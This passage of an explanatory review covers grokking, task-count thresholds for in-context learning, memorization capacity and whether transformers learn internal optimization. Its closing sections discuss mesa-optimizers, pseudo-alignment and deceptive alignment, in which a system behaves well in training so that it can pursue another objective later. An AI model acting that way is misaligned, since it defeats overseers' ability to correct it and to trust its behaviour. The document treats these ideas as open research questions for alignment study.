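| He and colleagues | Modular rule, two hidden numbers | 6 layers | Before any later fading | At least 75% accuracy on new tasks | 256 of 841 |
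| Nguyen and Reddy | Item and label, 63 numbers per item | 1 attention layer and an MLP | Up to about 450,000 steps | Copies the labels of new items | About 10,000 |

The three rows from Raventós and colleagues are the easiest to compare because they use the same type of task and the same criterion. Only the 12-layer row isolates the effect of the number of coefficients. The step from 4 to 8 layers also doubles the width, so those two rows don't show whether depth or width matters more. The 12-layer runs also used a learning rate ten times lower than most of the others.

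The figures of 64 and 94 Markov chains are also roughly comparable, since both are the number of chains at which the general solution appears in two-layer networks trained on ten-state chains. The estimate of 7,000 chains concerns whether that solution lasts, so the gap between it and 94 doesn't measure how hard it is to learn to count pairs. The estimate is also hard to compare with the regression thresholds, because a transition matrix takes more information to store than a vector of 8 coefficients.

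Comparing the remaining rows would be misleading because the tasks differ so much in size. A modular rule is one of 841 possibilities, a scrambled dataset comes with a matrix of more than 600,000 random numbers, and a labeled item adds a single bit to memorize. Dividing each threshold by the size of its task would not make them comparable, because the general solutions differ as much as the tasks do.

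## Is this the same thing as grokking?

Grokking is a better-known switch from memorizing to generalizing. The network fits its training examples early and generalizes to held-out ones much later. Grokking also requires enough data, but the data are examples of a single task, and the network usually memorizes them before it generalizes.

### One table with half of it missing

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of a single operation, such as division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out from the equations how the numbers relate. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. They trained the network on a random half and tested it on the other half.

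The network fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of generalizing after 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on the other half approached 100% only after nearly a million steps.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. One table showed the result of combining any two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. When training covered 25–30% of it, each percentage point less raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, so generalizing would take five to eight times as long at 25% as at 30%. Fitting the training examples always took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. When training covered much more of the table, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose nearly together, so the long delay is typical only near the smallest share that lets the network generalize.

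Below that share, networks did not generalize before training ended. They might have needed more training, or they might never have generalized. For some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, networks did not generalize within 100,000 steps even when trained on 95% of the table.

With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, so grokking doesn't require it.

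### A critical number of examples

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to a difference in cost between two circuits. Both can fit the training data, but only the general one works on the rest of the table. Once all the training answers are right, the network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights back down, so training minimizes

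$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures the errors, $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with a smaller $\|\theta\|$. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to form, the network first memorizes and then shifts towards the general circuit, because the shift lowers the total.

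Each extra training example is one more thing for the memorizing circuit to store, while the general circuit already answers it correctly. Let $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ be the size of the weights that the memorizing circuit needs for $D$ examples at a given confidence, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ the size that the general circuit needs. The critical dataset size is where the two are equal:

$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}.$$

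Below the critical size, memorizing is more efficient than generalizing, and grokking should not happen. The equation does not contain the weight decay strength $\alpha$, so changing $\alpha$ should not affect the critical size.

Varma and colleagues tested this mainly on addition modulo 113, a table of 12,769 equations. To measure how memorizing affects the size of the weights, they trained networks on random answers, which have no general rule to learn. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given confidence as the number of examples grew, while networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit did not.

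The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table and then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, the networks went back to memorizing, and their test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The change was sharp and came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. This is good evidence for the theory because the smaller dataset contained nothing that contradicted the general solution.

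Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. In a search for such mixtures, at least six of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 equations showed semi-grokking, a late rise to only middling test accuracy, such as 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, so some of the six might also have generalized fully with more training.

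The explanation's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, but grokking also occurs without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar inherent bias toward the general circuit. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a later study of very small networks, directly measures a coverage threshold and treats the critical dataset size as its counterpart.

### Examples and tasks

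The two kinds of experiment correspond as follows:

| | Grokking | Task-count experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Part of one table, repeated many times | Usually fresh examples from a fixed list of tasks |
| What has to be large enough | Number of examples | Number of tasks |
| Test of generalization | Held-out examples of the same task | Examples from new tasks |
| What a memorizing network stores | Individual answers | Whole tasks |
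| Training loss | Both solutions can bring it near zero | Usually lower for memorizing |
| Usual order | Memorizing, then generalizing | In the middle range, generalizing, then memorizing |

"Generalize" therefore means different things in the two cases. A network that has grokked division modulo 97 has learned one rule and can apply it to new inputs. In the task-count experiments, a network that can do this for every training task still counts as memorizing.

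In Nguyen and Reddy's label-copying experiment, each item and its label form both one example and one task, so the number of examples equals the number of tasks. As in grokking, the network can answer every training question by either memorizing or using the general solution, which here is copying. But above the threshold number of tasks, the network learns copying first, and copying may later fade. So memorizing doesn't necessarily come first when both solutions have the same training loss.

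### What weight decay has to do

In grokking, the general solution takes over after the network has fitted its training data. The remaining errors are tiny, so something other than correcting them must favour the general solution. In the regression and Markov-chain experiments, the general solution forms while it still reduces the loss substantially, so it can appear without weight decay. It may need weight decay or a similar pressure to last, because memorizing would reduce the loss further. Gibson and colleagues describe the general solution's later disappearance as a form of overfitting.

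A rough extension of the efficiency argument covers both cases. Let $\Delta L(M)$ be how much worse the general solution fits $M$ training tasks, and let $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ and $\theta_{\text{gen}}$ be the weights of the two solutions. The general solution has the lower total loss if

$$\Delta L(M) < \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\|\theta_{\text{mem}}(M)\|^2 - \|\theta_{\text{gen}}\|^2\Big).$$

In grokking, the left side is close to zero, so only the sign of the difference in brackets matters and $\alpha$ drops out. In regression, the left side is positive, so stronger weight decay should lower the threshold. Both predictions match the results. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found fell with stronger weight decay, while the critical size in grokking did not change. The argument only covers which solution is better in the end, and training may not find that solution. It also needs some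 substitute for weight decay when $\alpha$ is zero.

With few tasks, memorizing fits the training data better and probably also takes smaller weights, so weight decay doesn't push the network toward the general algorithm. This could be why Kirsch and colleagues' memorizing image classifiers didn't generalize late in training, even with strong weight decay.

In both ungrokking and transient generalization, a network switches from a general solution to memorizing. But ungrokking begins when researchers remove training data, which makes memorizing more efficient than the general solution. Transient generalization happens while the list of tasks stays the same, and in regression and Markov chains, the lower training loss from memorizing is enough to explain it.

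The handwritten-character experiments of Singh and colleagues are closer to grokking because memorization and in-context learning can each answer every training question. Varma and colleagues suggest that in-context learning survived under weight decay because it was the more efficient solution. Nguyen and Reddy made in-context learning fade by penalizing the attention layer, which does the copying, more heavily than the rest of the network. Weight decay therefore preserves a general solution only if the particular penalty used is smaller for that solution than for memorization.

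### How much can a network store?

If a shortage of memory caused these switches, a network's capacity should predict them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training GPT-2-style transformers on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. They then counted how many fewer bits were needed to encode the data using the trained network.

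The number of stored bits rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

On real text, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity was nearly full. Loss on new text was worst when the dataset was about as large as that capacity, and it improved quickly with more data. One explanation Morris and colleagues mention is that a full network must share information between examples to save space. They call this improvement "grokking", but it appears across networks trained on different amounts of data. In that respect it is more like a task-count threshold than the delay Power and colleagues found within a single run.

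Their figure allows a rough check on whether the task thresholds are limits on storage. At its threshold, the eight-layer regression network of Raventós and colleagues had between eight and nine weights per coefficient, or about 30 bits, which is more than enough to store it. Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain network had nearly 40 bits for each free probability at its threshold of 94 chains, but only about half a bit at its threshold of 7,000. Of these three thresholds, only the one at 7,000 chains looks like a storage limit. These estimates overstate the storage available, because the networks need some of their weights to retrieve and use what the others store.

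Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same kind of measurement to grokking. Their small transformers stored only about 0.79 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 97 contains about 31,000 bits, so a network with about 39,000 weights should be able to memorize it. Many larger networks generalized immediately instead of memorizing first.

They then measured two times for networks of each size. The memorizing time was how long the network took to fit an equally large set of random answers, and the generalizing time was how long it took to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half of the real table. The memorizing time depended mostly on the fraction $f$ of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

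$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 f}$$

passes through the data. A network that the data would fill to 10% needs about 37 passes, while one that they would fill to 50% needs about 3,100.

Larger networks both memorized and generalized faster, but the memorizing time fell more steeply. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Across ten primes, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.99, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. By a rough calculation from the paper's fitted formulas, the two times for the table modulo 97 are equal at around 150,000 weights, nearly four times the number needed to store the data.

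Capacity therefore matters here because a network with more spare room memorizes faster. The result also shows that a smaller network can learn the same table without any delay, so memorizing first is not a fixed property of modular arithmetic.

The formulas also implied that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. None of the sizes tested grokked in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199, but there were five exceptions at smaller primes above the predicted limit. The generalizing time is an imperfect measure, because the network may also be memorizing during those runs.

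### Image generators

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, train on single examples, as in grokking. But a diffusion model reaches the lowest possible training loss by reproducing its training images, so memorizing has an advantage, as in regression.

The order of events also matches the task-count experiments. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* describes generators trained on 128 to 32,768 small grey pictures of faces. With one network size, the quality of new images levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many pictures were in the training set. Memorizing began only after about 300 steps per training picture, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and five million for 16,384. With around 330 pictures, memorizing would begin just as quality levelled off. The paper counts an image as copied if its distance to the nearest training picture is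 less than a third of its distance to the next nearest.

Making these networks wider shortened both times in the same proportion, so the two times were still equal at about the same number of pictures. But in Song and Ye's experiments, a larger network could change which solution came first, because the added size sped up memorizing more than it sped up learning the general solution.

One proposed reason generators learn the general solution first is that networks tend to learn smooth functions before irregular ones. A function that works for faces in general is smooth, while one that reproduces particular pictures has to change abruptly between them. This tendency may not favor the general solution in modular arithmetic, because the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols.

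A model can start memorizing before it has learned the full general solution. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) also found that the training time before memorizing starts grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On data from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, models trained on a moderate amount of data learned only the lowest levels before they started to memorize. With more data, they learned the whole grammar first.

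*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that, in experiments on small colour photographs, it was hard to find a setup that produced reasonable images and also led to memorizing within a manageable training time. It conjectures that most practical datasets are so large that memorizing would begin only after an unreasonable amount of training.

### How much can one theory cover?

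A common description is possible if one separates which solution forms first from which has the lower total loss, including any penalty on the weights:

| | Memorizing has the lower total loss | The general solution has the lower total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing forms first | The network keeps memorizing, as with few tasks or a very small part of a table | Grokking |
| The general solution forms first | Transient generalization, as with intermediate task counts and many image generators | The network generalizes early and continues to do so, as with enough tasks or a small network on modular division |

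Grokking and transient generalization are opposite cases in this scheme. More data helps the general solution in both respects, because it slows memorizing and also makes memorizing less efficient or reduces its advantage in fit. This explains why both phenomena have a threshold and why the two thresholds may have different mechanisms.

The scheme classifies outcomes but does not predict the numbers. The efficiency account gives a reason the general solution wins in the end, but it assumes that this solution forms slowly. Varma and colleagues list the cause of that slowness as an open question. Nguyen and Reddy derive how long copying takes to form, but they had to measure how memorization time grows with the number of pairs.

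The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues works best for the bottom row of the table. When two solutions fit equally well, it favours the simpler one from the start, as it does with label copying. For a large table of equations, the simpler solution is the general one, so the formula alone cannot produce the long period of memorizing that defines grokking.

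## Does the general solution count as learned optimization?

Ridge regression gives the coefficients that minimize a penalized squared error. A network that matches it on new tasks therefore behaves as if it solved an optimization problem for every input sequence. It is harder to establish whether the network also optimizes internally, and the answer depends partly on what counts as optimization.

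### A definition based on internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. An optimizer searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Training is the base optimizer because it searches the possible weights for ones that give a low loss. If training produces a network that also runs an optimization process, the network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" describes the network's algorithm and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it.

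Behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that works, but the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes borderline cases hard to judge.

A network that switches to the general solution doesn't necessarily switch to learned optimization. In regression, the memorizing predictor weights its stored vectors by their squared error, which looks like an exhaustive search of a short list. The general solution, the ridge formula, compares no candidates, so the definition of learned optimization, taken literally, fits the memorizing predictor better. In the memorizing networks that Gibson and colleagues traced, the task vector seems to hold a probability for every stored chain, which suggests that these networks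 score all the chains in parallel.

### Why many tasks might favour an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse environments favour mesa-optimizers. They imagine an environment with $N$ instances, each needing its own policy. Training can either tune the network for every instance in advance or produce a network that works out what to do when it encounters an instance. They measure both kinds of work in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies.

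Training supplies $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A learned optimizer that supplies $x$ bits costs $f(x)$ of them to produce. The rest goes into tuning and has to be divided among the $N$ instances, whereas the learned optimizer can apply all its $x$ bits to the current instance. The best $x$ is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't, so learned optimization becomes more attractive. But the paper doesn't specify $f$, and its shape determines whether the change is gradual or sudden. As an invented example, let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. The best $x$ is then $N/2$, until $x$ reaches $\sqrt{P} = 100$, where the learned optimizer uses up the whole budget.

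| Instances $N$ | Bits from the learned optimizer | Bits from tuning, per instance | Learned optimizer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 2% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 150 | 75 | 29 | 72% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

There is no threshold here. If the cost is $f(x) = 100x$ instead, the total becomes $P/N + x(1 - 100/N)$, and the best $x$ jumps from 0 to 100 as $N$ passes 100. So the argument predicts the direction of the change but not how sharp it is.

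The two cost functions also give different results for longer training. With the quadratic cost and 200 instances, raising $P$ to 40,000 leaves the learned optimizer at 100 bits but adds 150 bits of tuning, so tuning again supplies most of the optimization. With the linear cost, the threshold stays at 100 instances however long training lasts. This difference resembles the disagreement over whether the task-count threshold rises with training time, but the resemblance is only suggestive because nobody has measured $f$ for a real network.

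Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they note that $N$ is vague because one can divide an environment into instances in several ways. The model also assumes that the instances have nothing in common, while similar regression vectors need similar predictions. More seriously, the $x$ bits could come from any procedure that adapts to the current instance, whether or not it searches, such as ridge regression or counting transitions. The task-count experiments fit the claim that diverse tasks move work from training to the moment of prediction, but they don't show that this work is a search.

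Compression gives a second reason to expect mesa-optimizers. A list of turns through a long maze can take more space than a program that finds a path through any maze, so a preference for short programs could favour the general program even if training contained only one maze. Wurgaft and colleagues use the same idea when they weigh a growing list of tasks against a short general formula. But searching takes time, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely. A transformer's running time is also limited, because its number of layers restricts how many steps it can run before each prediction.

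### Gradient descent in one attention layer

The best evidence for learned optimization comes from linear regression. Gradient descent starts with an estimate of the coefficients and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With $n$ examples, a starting estimate of zero and a learning rate $\eta$, one step on half the mean squared error gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1^\top x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

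A linear attention layer can compute the second expression directly. It compares the query $x$ with each earlier input $x_i$ and adds up the outputs $y_i$, each weighted by the result of its comparison. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) constructs weights that make one such layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent, so a stack of layers performs several.

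To check whether training finds these weights, they then trained a single layer on noiseless regression with ten coefficients and ten examples per task. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. When they applied the layer repeatedly with smaller steps, the loss fell just as it does in gradient descent. These tests are strong evidence about how the layer works because they compare the weights as well as the outputs.

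But one gradient step from zero is very modest optimization. Its result is the average of the products $y_i x_i$ times a constant. Garg and colleagues included this average among their simple baselines, as an alternative to least squares. A search could begin with this step, but whether that makes the step itself a search is mostly a choice of words.

Several steps make a better case for learned optimization than one, because each step corrects the error left by the step before. Suppose the true slope is 2, the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and $\eta = 0.3$. Each step removes three quarters of the remaining error, so the first three steps give slopes of 1.5, 1.875 and about 1.97.

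### Deeper networks and faster methods

With more layers, the trained networks did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j.$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs as columns and $\gamma$ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. In plain gradient descent, these directions force the steps to be small, which slows progress in all the others. Evening out the variation therefore speeds up learning.

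Averaging the trained and constructed weights also worked for a network that applies the same layer twice. For a network with five different layers, GD++ reproduced the predictions almost perfectly once the researchers had tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. But averaging the weights after the simple rescaling now raised the loss, so the evidence for the five-layer network comes mainly from its outputs.

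Theory also supports this. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the best weights for such a network carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a matrix to scale the step differently in different directions. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a network with $L$ attention layers can run $L$ such steps, one per layer, from any starting estimate. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The paper then optimizes the gradient descent process itself and does not examine trained weights.

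A further study came closer to ordinary language-model training. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next observation $s_{t+1}$ of a changing system. In the simplest version, a fixed matrix turns each observation into the next, apart from noise. Every sequence had a new matrix. The researchers proposed that the network fits its own matrix $\Phi$ to each sequence by minimizing

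$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

They found that an early layer joins neighbouring observations into pairs, which is also the first step of an induction head. These pairs are the training examples for the inner regression problem. In the algorithm they propose, the later layers gradually approximate the matrix inverse that ridge regression requires, and a single gradient step then gives nearly the ridge answer.

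Several results support this proposal. Linear decoders could recover the product of this inverse and the current observation, and were more accurate on later layers. As the context grew, the error of a seven-layer standard transformer fell almost exactly as the error of seven steps of the algorithm did, although the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy and not to imitate the network. When the observations had many dimensions, the researchers could also replace an attention layer after the first with a linear one and lose little performance. This is evidence against the network relying on an induction head's matching step, which needs strongly nonlinear attention.

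The decoders also recovered the next observation better from later layers, but any network that refines its prediction layer by layer would show this. The result for the inverse is more specific, but a successful decoder shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it. In the six-layer linear-attention network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights of each head with 16 numbers and lose almost nothing, but they found it hard to relate the compressed formula to their algorithm.

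According to *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025), Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a suitably trained linear-attention transformer can write out a sequence of coefficient estimates, each one a gradient step from the last. The number of steps then no longer depends on the number of layers. This is clear evidence that transformers can learn an iterative method, but the networks in the task-count experiments predict the answer directly, without writing out intermediate estimates.

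### The same predictions from different algorithms

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) presents transformers constructed to carry out two methods of linear regression. One performs gradient descent and needs internal vectors whose width grows in proportion to the number of coefficients $d$. The other uses a formula to update the exact ridge regression solution after each example, and its width grows as $d^2$. The second method is iterative but involves no search, much as one can update a running average without trying different values.

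Akyürek and colleagues also trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless regression with eight coefficients. Its predictions were close to those of least squares and much further from those of a single gradient step. The best-matching textbook method changed with the network's depth and the amount of noise. They report preliminary evidence that late layers encode the estimated coefficients and summary matrices of the data, but more than one algorithm uses these quantities.

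Garg and colleagues point out that least squares is the best possible estimator in this kind of noiseless problem, so any network that learns the problem well will match it. A network's errors are therefore better evidence of which algorithm it uses. Gradient descent stopped after a few steps, for example, leaves the largest errors in the directions where the inputs vary least. So the comparisons with shallow networks are more informative than a large network's match with the optimum.

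The same problem affects the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained above the regression threshold. The main experiments on gradient descent don't resolve it, because they used a new task for every sequence and so have no task-count threshold. They are still indirectly relevant, because small networks above the threshold ended up with nearly the same solution in their weights as networks trained on unlimited tasks. If networks trained on unlimited tasks use an iterative method, those above the threshold probably use it too.

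### Do language models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights perform gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. They accept that the constructions support the first claim but argue that these provide little evidence for the second, because the regression networks were trained directly on sequences of worked examples.

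Some of their objections concern the weights. At the scale of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the 2022 construction's matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This objection is fairly weak, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so the individual matrices can be dense. The construction also builds the number of examples into the weights, with no account of how a network would adjust to a different number. In GPT-J, another language model, the ability to learn from examples stayed about the same while the weights kept changing. The ability therefore doesn't require one particular setting of the weights, but many settings could implement the same algorithm.

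Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in their input. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference on LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. The result counts against an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, but not against every learned optimizer, since a method that processes examples one at a time can also depend on their order. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

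Whether the general solution counts as learned optimization was still an open question in 2026. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes gradient descent, implicit Bayesian inference, induction heads and function vectors (compact summaries of a task, like task vectors) as complementary accounts of in-context learning. These accounts can overlap because Bayesian inference describes what the network computes, while gradient descent and induction heads are ways of computing it.

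### A verdict for each setting

Four criteria help determine whether a general solution counts as learned optimization: the network should learn from examples in its input, run an iterative procedure, and represent an objective, and that objective should be able to differ from the one used in training. The first criterion is easy to meet. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that even ordinary least squares qualifies as an in-context learner, because it takes a set of examples and returns predictions.

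| Setting | Learns from examples | Iterative procedure | Represents an objective | Objective could differ | Learned optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, several linear-attention layers | Yes | Yes, roughly one step per layer | Only through the update rule | Yes, in a narrow sense | Yes, a simple form |
| Regression, standard transformer | Yes | Probably | Through the update rule, if iterative | Yes, if iterative | Plausible |
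| Scrambled image datasets | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open |
| Markov chains, induction head | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Label copying | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Modular rules | Yes | Unclear | No sign of one | No sign of one | Probably not |
| Pseudo-random numbers | Yes | No sign of one | No sign of one | No sign of one | Probably not |
| Parity with written steps | Yes | Yes, one secret bit at a time | No sign of one | No sign of one | Not shown |
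| Arithmetic tables after grokking | No | Not shown | No sign of one | No sign of one | No |

For regression, the answer depends largely on how explicit an objective has to be. The weights of the constructed networks implement an update that reduces the squared error, but no layer calculates the error itself, so the objective is present only in the form of the update. A strict reading of the definition would exclude these networks, but it might also exclude ordinary gradient descent programs that calculate the gradient and never the loss. The multi-layer networks therefore seem close enough to count as simple optimizers, while a single layer that computes an average does not.

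Kirsch and colleagues' image classifier has the most general behaviour but the least evidence about its mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues discuss earlier meta-learning work which argues that a network must be running its own learning procedure if it can solve very different problems without retraining. That argument applies well to a classifier that learns unfamiliar datasets. But by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a learning procedure is an optimizer only if it searches, and the classifier could work without searching, by comparing images and combining the labels of similar ones.

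Induction heads are a clearer case. The proportion of times that one symbol has followed another is also the value that makes the observed sequence most probable, just as ridge regression gives the lowest penalized error. The circuit computes this proportion in one pass, without trying other values. Attention does compare the current symbol with every earlier position, but this is a lookup rather than an evaluation of possible answers, and counting it as optimization would make every transformer an optimizer.

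Von Oswald's group suggested in 2022 that induction heads could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. In 2023, the group placed them at the opposite extreme from the mesa-optimizers it studied, because induction heads need sharply nonlinear attention and those mesa-optimizers need almost linear attention. The second view is more useful here because it separates two mechanisms that respond differently to the same data.

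In the modular-rule networks, ratio matching is also a lookup followed by a multiplication. Modular regression combines several examples and might involve more steps, but He et al. could not fully trace how the network does it. The known parts of the pseudo-random-number network take the largest number so far and copy repeating digits, which requires no search. The parity task requires the network to write out the steps as part of its answer, so identifying the secret bits one after another doesn't show that it tests possible bits against an objective. A network that has grokked an arithmetic table applies one fixed rule and has no new task to learn.

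### Could the learned objective be the wrong one?

Hubinger and colleagues worry about mesa-optimizers mainly because a learned objective can agree with the training objective during training and differ from it later, which they call pseudo-alignment. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might be searching for doors or for red objects, since both would produce the same behavior in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that searches for red objects would skilfully reach the wrong target.

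The 2023 experiments include a small example of such a mismatch. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to predict sequences in which every observation depends on the one before, then gave them ordinary regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The early layer still paired each item with the next, so it correctly paired $x_1$ with $y_1$ but also paired $y_1$ with $x_2$, which are unrelated. With $n$ examples, the inner regression problem contained $n - 1$ false pairs. The error rose briefly before falling, and stayed higher than necessary.

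An exact least-squares method that used the same pairs also showed the early rise. The fault therefore lay in the objective the network had built from its input, not in how well it optimized that objective. Training a single extra symbol to separate the examples improved the results considerably. A procedure that suited the training sequences had solved the wrong problem on new ones, which has the same form as pseudo-alignment, though the paper does not use that term.

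Most failures in the task-count experiments do not come from a wrong objective. The memorizing predictor for regression scores its candidates by the right measure and fails only because its list of candidates is incomplete. Since a network can be confidently wrong on a new task without having a wrong objective, poor performance outside the training tasks is weak evidence of pseudo-alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that restricting the training tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely. But this would not remove everything that resembles search, because a network that memorizes a short list of tasks may still score every task on the list.

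The objectives found so far are very limited. They measure how well a small model fits the current sequence, and they disappear when the sequence ends. The most serious case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to pursue another objective later. Such a system would need an objective that extends beyond the current input, some model of the training process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. The regression networks meet none of these conditions. They show that training for prediction can produce an inner optimization process, but they provide little evidence about whether a larger system would acquire lasting goals.
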